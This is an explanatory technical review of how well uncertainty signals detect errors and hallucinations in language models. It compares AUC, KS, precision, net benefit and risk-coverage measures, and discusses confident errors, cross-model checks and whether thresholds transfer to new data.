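Many developers use uncertainty signals to look for hallucinations, which differ slightly from wrong answers. RAGTruth is a set of summaries and other texts that models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators marked any passage that the document did not support, even if it was true. Agnimo and colleagues computed 46 signals for responses by Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They used 1,960 prompts from RAGTruth and 2,000 for each of three other tasks: short factual answers, long factual texts, and questions about things that don't exist, which the model should refuse to answer.

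No signal worked reliably across all four tasks. Most were at least moderately useful for short factual answers, but many were close to chance on RAGTruth. The signals' rankings on different tasks were barely correlated, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.1. Rankings were more consistent across models on the same task, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.71. A signal that does well on trivia questions may therefore be a poor choice for checking summaries.

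For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the number of tokens in the response was the best predictor of errors, with an AUC of 0.75. The best uncertainty signal, which is based on the model's attention weights, had an AUC of 0.69. Longer responses have more room for an unsupported passage, and the share of responses with at least one rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Among responses of similar length, the token count had an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.57.

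Some signals also change with length, so part of their AUC may come from length. The probability of the whole response, for example, shrinks with every token. When the researchers grouped responses into fifths by length, this probability still had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.75 within each fifth for Mistral-7B, so it carried information beyond length. For both Llama models, its AUC within the groups was near or below chance.

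### Semantic entropy and common misconceptions

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that did not account for meaning. Later tests show that this result depends heavily on the questions.

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with Qwen2-7B, and of 0.55 to 0.60 across four small models. Token entropy had an AUC of at most 0.52. A model assigns high probability to misconceptions it has learned, so signals based on its output reflect how strongly it favours an answer rather than whether the answer is true. On three ordinary question sets, another output signal, the probability Qwen2-7B assigned to an answer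 being true, had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95.

Probes on the models' internal activations reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the models contain some information about their errors that their output doesn't reveal. But the comparison with semantic entropy may exaggerate the gap. The probes read activations while the model processed a right and a wrong answer that the researchers supplied for each question. Semantic entropy is calculated for each question, so it can't distinguish between two answers to the same one. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly, with an average AUC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other question sets. Training on several sets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models.

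The weakness also appears in larger models and on questions that don't target misconceptions. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested how well disagreement in meaning among a model's own samples reveals errors on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUC was 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

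### The ceiling set by confident errors

Confident errors limit the AUC and KS of any signal based on disagreement among samples, however cleverly it measures the disagreement.

Let a be the share of incorrect outputs with no disagreement, and b the share of correct outputs with none. An incorrect output with no disagreement has the lowest possible signal, so it can never rank above a correct one. At best it ties, which happens in a share ab of all pairs and earns half credit. The remaining share 1 − a of incorrect outputs could at most have higher signals than every correct output. Hence

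AUC ≤ (1 − a) + ab/2 = 1 − a(1 − b/2).

Any threshold that flags only outputs with some disagreement misses the share a of errors that have none, so the hit rate is at most 1 − a. A threshold of zero flags every output and so doesn't separate errors from correct outputs. One-sided KS is therefore at most 1 − a.

*Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data*, by Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, gives the numbers needed to calculate this limit. Five open models tried to match 2,000 table entries to the right items in Wikidata, a public database, each making ten attempts per entry. For each entry, they chose from a list that usually had at least 45 candidates. One model chose "Bilen people", an ethnic group, in all ten samples for an entry, so the entropy was zero even though the answer was wrong.

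For Gemma-2-9B, 10% of the entries were wrong in every sample with no variation, and 9% were wrong in every sample with some variation. Another 67% were always right, and 14% were sometimes right. If only the entries that were never right count as errors, then

a = 0.10/0.19 = 0.53 and b = 0.67/0.81 = 0.83.

The AUC cannot exceed 1 − 0.53 × (1 − 0.41) = 0.69, and the KS statistic cannot exceed 0.47. The other models have very different limits.

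| Model | Always right | Never right, no variation | Never right, some variation | Sometimes right | Highest AUC | Highest KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 1% | 17% | 67% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 2% | 15% | 43% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18% | 6% | 36% | 40% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 10% | 9% | 14% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| TableLlama | 79% | 3% | 1% | 17% | 0.56 | 0.25 |

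The two models that always got the most entries right have the lowest highest-possible AUCs. They made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were the same in every sample. If this holds more generally, disagreement among samples becomes a weaker signal as models improve, but five models are too few to establish that. TableLlama's highest possible AUC is especially uncertain because its percentages are small and rounded. It could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.63.

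The limit also depends on what counts as an error. In their ROC analysis, Bono and colleagues counted an entry as an error if the model got it right in fewer than half of the samples. This rule adds some of the "sometimes right" entries to the errors. Those entries all show disagreement, so a falls. For Gemma-2-9B, the limit under this rule is between 0.69 and 0.85.

Drawing more samples can also lower a, but if a model gives a different answer only 2% of the time, ten samples will still all agree in 82% of cases. A higher temperature has a similar effect, but it also adds disagreement to answers the model would otherwise get right. Bono and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and found that moderate values worked best.

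The same formula applies to any signal that gives many outputs its lowest uncertainty value. On MMLU, Gemma 3 1B stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. If that share was the same for right and wrong answers, the AUC could not exceed 0.50, however well the signal ranked the remaining 4%. Token probabilities usually avoid this limit because they can differ between two answers even when the model repeats each one in every sample. But they can still be high for a learned misconception, as the TruthfulQA results show.

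A new version of a model can raise the AUC by correctly answering questions that the old version got confidently wrong, or by giving its wrong answers to them lower confidence. To separate these effects, Cacioli examined questions that an older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the AUC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The newer model answered 83% of 321 such questions correctly, but its confidence on the rest had hardly changed. On 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong, its average confidence was 91. The AUC therefore rose mainly because the newer model made fewer confident errors, rather than because it gave its errors lower confidence.

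Claude Opus improved in a different way. Its AUC rose from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5. The newer version corrected only 35% of 80 confident errors, but average confidence on the uncorrected ones fell from 89 to 81.

### Checking against a second model

Disagreement between models can reveal errors that one model repeats in every sample, unless the other models make the same mistake. Often they don't. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer.

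As an illustration, suppose this share also applied to the entries that Gemma-2-9B got wrong without variation. The share of errors with no disagreement would fall from 0.53 to 0.05, and the ceiling on the AUC would rise from 0.69 to at least 0.95. The AUC would rise by less, because the two models also disagree when only the second is wrong.

Hamidieh and colleagues measured the actual gain from comparing a model's answers with those of other models. Their signal was the average difference in meaning between them. In their main experiment, they took two answers from each of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To keep the number of answers equal, the baseline signal used ten answers from a single model. A larger language model judged which answers were right.

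The signal from several models had a higher average AUC on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 0.14 on questions within a conversation, and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers also checked whether the gain came from confident errors. For the 5% of answers on which a model's own samples differed least, they subtracted the disagreement among those samples from the model's disagreement with the other models. This difference was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. It separated them less well when the model's own samples already disagreed. A user with a limited budget should therefore not reserve the second model for answers that already look doubtful, as some earlier methods do.

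*Too Consistent to Detect* has a second model read the first model's answer, then trains a probe on the second model's activations to predict whether the answer is right. This improved the detection of consistent errors, even when the second model had 3 billion parameters.

Comparing answers is a poor way to detect errors when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of the same article can differ a lot, so disagreement can be high even when both are correct. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, disagreement between models was most informative on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. The gain from using it was small on TruthfulQA, which the researchers attribute to the variety of acceptable answers. Shared misconceptions are another likely reason, because models trained on similar text can all repeat the same false claim, and comparing their answers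 would then miss the error.

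## What does a given AUC or KS achieve once flags are acted on?

How useful a flag is depends on how common errors are, which neither AUC nor KS measures. For example, in the equal-variance normal model, a signal with an AUC of 0.80 flags 72% of the errors and 28% of the correct outputs at its KS threshold. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it flags 36 errors and 262 correct outputs, so only 12% of the flagged outputs are wrong.

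| Error rate | Outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Error rate among unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 53% | 14% |
| 5% | 30% | 12% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 28% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

A signal's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is easiest to work out from odds. The odds that a flagged output is wrong equal the odds that any output is wrong, multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 2.6 here, so at an error rate of 5% a flag raises the odds of an error from 1:19 to about 1:7. If the model improves and the signal's AUC stays the same, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

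A higher threshold gives better precision but misses more errors. For half of the flags to be right at an error rate of 5%, the hit rate must be 19 times the false-alarm rate, and at that threshold the signal above catches only about 6.5% of the errors. Screening programmes for rare diseases have the same difficulty, and Bujang (2026) notes in *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* that they sometimes need a false-alarm rate below 1%. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, the signal would catch 13% of the errors. If 1% of the outputs were wrong, about one flag in nine would then be right.

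The precision-recall curve shows this trade-off by plotting precision against the hit rate. A useless signal has a precision equal to the error rate at every threshold, so the error rate is the baseline for the area under the curve, as Agnimo and colleagues note for a constant signal. An area of 0.30 is therefore no better than the baseline when the error rate is 30%, but far above it when the error rate is 1%.

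Some researchers recommend the precision-recall area over the AUC when errors are rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AUC isn't misleading in such cases, because it measures discrimination and is not meant to reflect how rare or harmful errors are. The paper criticizes the precision-recall area for mixing discrimination with the error rate, having no clear interpretation, and taking no direct account of correct outputs that went unflagged.

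### Two signals with the same AUC and KS

Signal A gives half the errors higher values than any correct output and mixes the other half evenly with the correct outputs. Its ROC curve rises from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), then runs straight to (1, 1). Signal B gives half the correct outputs lower values than any error and mixes the other half evenly with the errors. Its ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then straight to (1, 1). Both signals have an AUC of 0.75 and a KS of 0.50.

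Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer has time to check 100 outputs and correct any errors. With signal A, the 100 outputs with the highest values are all errors, so the error rate falls from 20% to 10%. With signal B, the top 600 outputs are a mixture of 200 errors and 400 correct outputs. Checking 100 of these finds about 33 errors, so the error rate falls to 16.7%. Checking 100 outputs at random would lower it to 18%.

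Signal B is better for deciding which outputs need no review. The 400 outputs with its lowest values are all correct, so the user can release half of all correct outputs unchecked. Signal A has no such group. After the reviewer has dealt with the 100 obvious errors, one in nine of the remaining outputs is wrong, and a lower value does not make an error less likely.

| Outputs reviewed | Error rate left by A | Error rate left by B |
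|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 8.9% | 13.3% |
| 40% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 0% |

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), which tests signals for checking a language model's reasoning, includes a proof that explains why the AUC can't tell such signals apart. With an error rate of π, the share of errors caught, averaged over every review budget from 0% to 100%, is

π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC.

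This is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70 for both A and B. The average gives a budget of 90% as much weight as a budget of 10%. The researchers still report the AUC so that others can compare results, but they base claims about practical use on fixed budgets and compare the signal with random selection at the same budget.

They also allow for a second check that turns a correct answer into a wrong one, which makes false alarms more harmful. If the reviewer in the example fixes 80% of the errors but spoils 10% of the correct outputs, the error rate after 100 reviews is 12% with signal A and 18% with signal B. Signal B lowers the rate by only two points because two thirds of the outputs it flags were already correct.

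Real signals can differ in the same way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compares two versions of a signal based on token probabilities, for models that write calls to software functions. Over ten data splits, the differences in AUC were small, and each version had the higher AUC on some splits. But one version had the better prediction rejection ratio on all ten. This ratio measures how much the error rate falls when the user rejects the most uncertain outputs, compared with random and perfect rejection.

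The precision-recall area does distinguish A from B, but its ranking depends on which class is positive. It is 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B when errors are the positives, and 0.89 for A and 0.94 for B when correct outputs are. A is therefore the better signal for finding errors, and B is better for finding safe outputs.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Many systems have no reviewer and can only withhold a flagged answer, so every false alarm deprives the user of a correct one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, May 2026) argues that with current signals, users lose too many correct answers this way. It finds that published AUCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Examples include 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

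To show how many correct answers are withheld at such values, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew the confidence of correct answers from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution, which favours high values, and that of wrong answers from a Beta(1.0, 1.3) distribution, which favours low ones. The two distributions overlap heavily and give an AUC of 0.71. They also recalibrated the confidence values so that poor calibration could not explain the result. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85, the share withheld was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when the AUC was 0.95 or higher.

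The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model no longer answers. Reaching it means catching 80% of the errors. At an AUC of 0.71, that leaves 5 wrong and 36 correct answers per 100 questions, so 12% of the answers a user sees are still wrong. Lowering that share to 5% requires giving up far more answers.

| AUC | Simulation, errors at 5% of all questions | Normal model, same target | Normal model, errors at 5% of answers given |
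|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% of correct answers lost | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | About 28% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.95 | Under 5% | 7% | 11% |

The simulation and the normal model agree closely for the same target, so most of the difference between the columns comes from how the error rate is defined. With the Beta distributions, meeting the stricter target would also mean losing about 97% of the correct answers.

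The shape of the ROC curve matters too. Signals A and B both have an AUC of 0.75, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues found. If 25% of the model's answers are wrong, withholding enough answers to catch 80% of the errors also withholds 60% of the correct answers with A and 40% with B. Reducing the error rate among the answers given to 5% means withholding 46% of the correct answers with B. With A, that error rate can't go below 14%, however many answers are withheld.

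Results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, fit the argument. Most leading models rarely decline to answer and make many errors, while the models that decline more often also give fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should still give its doubtful answers but word them as doubtful. This doesn't improve discrimination, so the model would still hedge many correct answers. But a hedged correct answer is more useful to the user than no answer, so each false alarm would be less harmful. Confident errors would remain, because the model wouldn't word them as doubtful.

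### What a miss costs

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to flag a correct output. With an error rate of π, the average cost per output is

π × (1 − hit rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

The KS threshold maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is guaranteed to minimise the cost only if the two rates have equal weight in this formula, which means that

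π × cost of a miss = (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm.

At an error rate of 20%, a miss must be 4 times as bad as a false alarm. It must be 19 times as bad at 5%, and 99 times as bad at 1%. In practice, the ratio need not change with the error rate in this way.

The next table uses the earlier signal, with an AUC of 0.80 in the normal model, and an error rate of 5%. It gives the total loss for 1,000 outputs, where one false alarm counts as 1.

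| Cost of a miss | Flag nothing | Flag everything | KS threshold | Best threshold | Outputs flagged at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 950 | 331 | 216 | 6% |
| 19 | 950 | 950 | 524 | 524 | 30% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 950 | 1,642 | 865 | 80% |

When a miss is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, using the KS threshold is worse than ignoring the signal. When a miss is 100 times as bad, the KS threshold is worse than checking every output, and even the best threshold reduces the total loss by only 9% relative to checking every output.

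Van Calster and colleagues therefore say that searching for the threshold with the largest Youden index is inconsistent with decision theory. The practice is still common. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing that threshold on validation data and then measuring balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate) on the test set. This is a consistent way to score signals, since balanced accuracy weights both rates equally, but it doesn't give a user the right threshold.

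Bujang's guideline bases the choice of threshold on the AUC. Below 0.7, it recommends catching at least 80% of cases. From 0.7 to 0.9, it suggests the Youden index, among other options, and from 0.9 upwards, aiming for no misses or no false alarms if possible. Its checklist also includes the question of which mistake is more harmful. The answer should largely determine the threshold, because misses can be worse for one user of a signal and false alarms worse for another.

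### Hand's criticism of KS and Gini

This problem arose in credit scoring long before it arose with language models. *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment* (Hand, 2004) points out that a lender treats everyone above the cut-off alike, so only the numbers of good and bad customers on each side matter. But KS and the Gini coefficient also depend on how the scores are spread out.

In one of Hand's examples, 10% of applicants are bad and the lender accepts everyone with a score above 0. The bad applicants' scores then move up and bunch together. The Gini coefficient among accepted applicants rises from 0.32 to 0.63, which looks like a large improvement, but the share of bad customers among them also rises, from 4.7% to 5.25%. More bad applicants are accepted, but they are easy to tell from the good ones because their scores are just above the cut-off.

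The example depends on leaving out rejected applicants, whose later behaviour a lender never sees. The Gini coefficient would fall from 0.52 to 0.47 if it were calculated over all applicants, which is a change in the right direction. For uncertainty signals, this warning matters most when researchers know whether an output is correct only if it was not flagged.

In Hand's example for KS, a bank intervenes when a customer's score falls below a cut-off. The scores of good and bad customers both rise and KS increases from 0.55 to 0.68, but the bank keeps the old cut-off. It now overlooks 50% of the bad customers instead of 31%, though it also bothers only 2% of the good ones instead of 16%. The result is worse on Hand's cost measure. With fixed costs, the change is harmful if overlooking a bad customer costs more than about 6.4 times as much as bothering a good one. The new scores could do better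 than the old ones at any cost ratio, but only if the bank changed the cut-off.

Hand also works out which costs the Gini coefficient implicitly assumes. Suppose a threshold is drawn at random from the scores, and the costs of the two mistakes are set so that this threshold is the best one. If the two costs are scaled to add up to one, the average cost is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC). The AUC corresponds to an average over all cost ratios, including some in which a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and others in which it is a tenth as bad. Because a bank usually knows which mistake is worse, Hand proposes naming the lowest, the most likely and the highest plausible threshold, and averaging the cost over that range. Hand argues that the measure must fit the purpose of the score, but doesn't reject KS and Gini altogether.

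### When some errors are worse than others

A wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong answer to an algebra exercise, but AUC and KS count each as one error. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for failure. Half of the questions have an answer, and the model should refuse the other half, for example because they lack necessary information. To set the penalties, language models compared four questions at a time and picked the one where failure would have the most serious consequences and the one where it would have the least serious. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with one based on the judgements of 25 people.

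A correct answer or a justified refusal earns one point. A wrong answer loses the question's cost, L, and an unnecessary refusal loses two points. If the question has an answer, a model that wants the most points should give its own answer when the probability of being right is at least

(L − 2)/(1 + L).

This is 50% for a cost of 5 and 86% for a cost of 20, so a single confidence threshold can't suit every question.

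The researchers rank the responses by a score, such as confidence, and replace the lowest-ranked ones with refusals. Their measure, UtilityAUC, averages the points over every possible number of responses kept, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. Of the 20 models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most correct answers, solving 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But its UtilityAUC was lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.82 for Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62% of the questions it should have refused, while Gemini refused 92%. Letting models reason at length didn't reliably help, because it raised the share of answerable questions they solved but lowered the share of justified refusals.

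These results mostly describe when models refuse, because the main comparison used whether the model answered as its score. In a smaller test with graded scores, stated confidence raised the UtilityAUC of five models by 0.03 to 0.07. Self-consistency over five samples lowered it by 0.010 and 0.015 for the two small models tested, and made almost no difference when the prompt reminded them that they could refuse. The ranking of the 20 models was fairly stable when the penalty for an unnecessary refusal was between 0.5 and 4 points, but changed substantially at 16 points and above. UtilityAUC also has the same weakness as the AUC for a user with a fixed budget, because it averages over every number of responses kept.

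### Measures for a particular use

A partial AUC covers only the false-alarm rates that a user would accept. Between 0% and 10%, signal A's average hit rate is 52.5% and signal B's is 10%, so A correctly gets the higher partial AUC for a user who can tolerate few false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues object that the acceptable limit depends on the error rate. Among 1,000 outputs, a false-alarm rate of 10% means 70 false alarms if there are 300 errors, but 99 if there are only 10.

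According to Sun et al. (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, users who withhold answers usually start instead by setting a maximum error rate for the outputs they accept, such as 5%. They then want the highest coverage, which is the largest share of outputs they can accept without exceeding that rate. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports coverage at an error rate of 20% alongside the AUC.

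The budget can determine which of two signals lets the user keep more outputs. When 20% of outputs are wrong and the budget is 5%, the user can keep none of the outputs with signal A and 47% with signal B. With a budget of 15%, the user can keep 94% with A and 73% with B.

Net benefit puts the costs of both mistakes into one number:

net benefit = share of outputs that are caught errors − w × share of outputs that are false alarms,

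where w is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0. A signal is useful only if it beats both that and flagging everything.

Van Calster and colleagues demonstrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91. If surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, w is 1/9 and they should operate when the estimated chance is at least 10%. ADNEX put 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours above that level, which gives a net benefit of

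414/894 − (1/9) × 164/894 = 0.443.

Giving all 894 women the advanced operation would score 0.428. Even with an AUC that Hosmer and Lemeshow would call "outstanding", the gain over that policy is equivalent to finding 14 more malignant tumours per 1,000 women with no added harm. The gain is small because nearly half of the tumours were malignant and missing one is so harmful that giving everyone the advanced operation is already a good policy.

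The same calculation distinguishes signals A and B. The table gives their net benefit at the best threshold when 20% of outputs are wrong.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag everything | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, B is useless, because only a third of the outputs with its highest values are wrong. When a miss is nine times as bad, A is no better than flagging everything. The signals do equally well when a miss is four times as bad, which is also when the KS threshold minimises expected loss for this error rate.

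A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cost ratios, so users who disagree about the costs can each find their own result. In the usual version, users flag every output whose estimated probability of being wrong exceeds the threshold implied by their costs. Acting on a poorly calibrated signal can therefore be worse than having no signal, even if its AUC is good. Entropy is not a probability, so users would first need labelled examples to convert it into one or to find the entropy threshold with the lowest cost.

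Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit or a similar measure, and a plot of the estimated probabilities for each group. They keep the AUC because developers can respond to poor discrimination by looking for better predictors, but they say no AUC value is high enough to make a model useful. The published version of their guide, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendations.

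### Do thresholds hold on new data?

All of these calculations assume that the threshold performs the same on new outputs as on the labelled ones. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested this assumption for 19 signals. They used 500 labelled answers to find the threshold for each target hit rate from 0 to 1, then measured the hit rate it achieved on 1,000 TriviaQA answers. The labelled answers came from TriviaQA itself, NaturalQA (also factual questions) or GSM8K (maths problems). The table gives the average difference between the target and achieved hit rates for five of the signals.

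| Signal | Llama-3-8B: TriviaQA | NaturalQA | GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: TriviaQA | NaturalQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Average log probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| LARS, a trained signal | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
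| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |

When thresholds came from labelled answers in the same dataset, most signals for Llama missed the target by less than 0.05. When thresholds came from GSM8K, the probability of "true" missed it by 0.255 on average. A miss of that size could mean catching 44% of the errors when aiming for 70%. The AUC on TriviaQA can't show this problem because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

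Semantic entropy was among the few signals that stayed fairly close to the target in every setting. For GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy and several other signals did better on TriviaQA with thresholds from NaturalQA than with those from TriviaQA itself, possibly because GPT-4o-mini makes fewer errors on TriviaQA, so 500 answers contain too few errors to set the threshold accurately.

Even stable hit and false-alarm rates would not guarantee a stable error rate among unflagged outputs. At the KS threshold of the signal with an AUC of 0.80, 2.0% of unflagged outputs are wrong when the overall error rate is 5%. If harder questions raise the overall rate to 10% and the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, 4.1% of unflagged outputs are wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) directly measures failures to meet a target error rate, using the average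 gap between the user's target and the error rate on test data.

Changes in the error rate also make it hard to tell whether a threshold has transferred well. *HalluScan* (2026) chose thresholds on one subject and tested them on others, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate. Thresholds scored 0.82 to 0.85 when moved between subjects with many hallucinations, but only 0.06 when moved to common-sense questions. Flagging every answer would score 0.96 on the scientific questions, where 93% of the answers contained hallucinations, and 0.05 on the common-sense questions, where 2.5% did. The difference in F1 is therefore weak evidence about the signals, and the common-sense result is based on only five errors.

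Some methods choose the threshold with a safety margin. Conformal risk control, for instance, computes an upper confidence limit for the error rate among accepted answers, then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit within the allowed error rate. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026), the standard method exceeded the allowed error rate in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups changed.

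The paper's own method sets separate thresholds for groups of questions, based on subject and difficulty. For two small models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it stayed within the budget in all 500 trials. But the share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of these models answered no questions.

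Thresholds set on one dataset can also work on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes setting them on LongFact and applying them to FactScore. The trade-off between errors and coverage got worse, but the error rates stayed broadly in line with their targets, especially when the targets were low. Both datasets test long factual texts, which may be why these thresholds carried over better than those that Bakman and colleagues moved from maths problems to trivia.

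## What distorts comparisons between signals, models and test sets?

Comparing two signals on the same outputs is fairly simple, because the errors are the same for both. Many published comparisons are less direct because researchers compare one model's AUC with another's, combine several test sets into one number, or use an automatic rule to decide which answers are wrong. Each of these can raise or lower an AUC or KS even if the signal separates errors from correct outputs just as well as before.

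### Models with different accuracy

Two models make different errors even on the same questions, so each AUC measures how well a signal finds a different set of errors. A model's AUC can rise when it gets more answers wrong. In the example of twelve outputs, suppose that the correct output at 0.70 were also wrong. The three pairs in which it ranked above an error would disappear, and the new error would rank above all seven remaining correct outputs. Accuracy would fall from 8/12 to 7/12, but the AUC would rise from 0.78 to 0.89 and KS from 0.50 to 0.66.

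Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, made the same change to a real classifier. They trained DenseNet, a neural network, on the small images of CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 of them. They then replaced the least confident correct predictions with wrong ones and left every confidence value unchanged.

| Predictions changed to errors | Accuracy | AUC | AURC (lower is better) |
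|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.00438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.00439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.00456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.00605 |

The altered versions have higher AUCs than the original, even though they are no more accurate at any threshold. Ding and colleagues concluded that comparing AUCs is fair only when the underlying predictions are the same, and that comparing them in other cases encourages developers to make their models less accurate. They recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), shown in the last column.

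The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the outputs a user keeps (the risk) against the share of outputs kept (the coverage), starting with the lowest signals. In the example, the four outputs with the lowest signals are correct, so the risk is 0 up to a coverage of 4/12. The fifth output is wrong, which raises the risk to 1/5, and the risk is 4/12 when the user keeps everything. The AURC is the average risk over the twelve coverage levels, here 0.157. It would rise to 0.172 if the output at 0.70 were also wrong, so the AURC gets worse when the model makes more errors.

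Ding and colleagues also proved that the two kinds of curve agree when accuracy is equal. If one signal's ROC curve is never below another's, its risk-coverage curve is never above the other's, and vice versa. At a fixed error rate π, each point on the ROC curve determines a point on the risk-coverage curve:

coverage = 1 − π × hit rate − (1 − π) × false-alarm rate,

risk = π × (1 − hit rate) / coverage.

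The theorem doesn't cover ROC curves that cross, and for those the two areas can rank signals differently. Signals A and B from the previous section both have an AUC of 0.75. At an error rate of 20%, the AURC is 0.116 for A and 0.078 for B. B does better because the outputs with its lowest values are all correct, while one in nine of the outputs with A's lowest values is wrong.

### A defence of the AUC

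Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They preferred the AUC to the AURC, which they said is very sensitive to accuracy and can hide a good signal. In their example, two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. One is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

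An investor who followed only the confident predictions of the 40% model would never make a mistake. Its AUC is 1, compared with 0.5 for the 95% model. But the AURC is much better for the 95% model, at 0.05 compared with 0.23. (Galil and colleagues give 0.12 instead of 0.23, but a perfect ranking with 60% errors has an AURC of 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.23. The order is the same either way.)

The same conflict occurred between real classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet did not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%.

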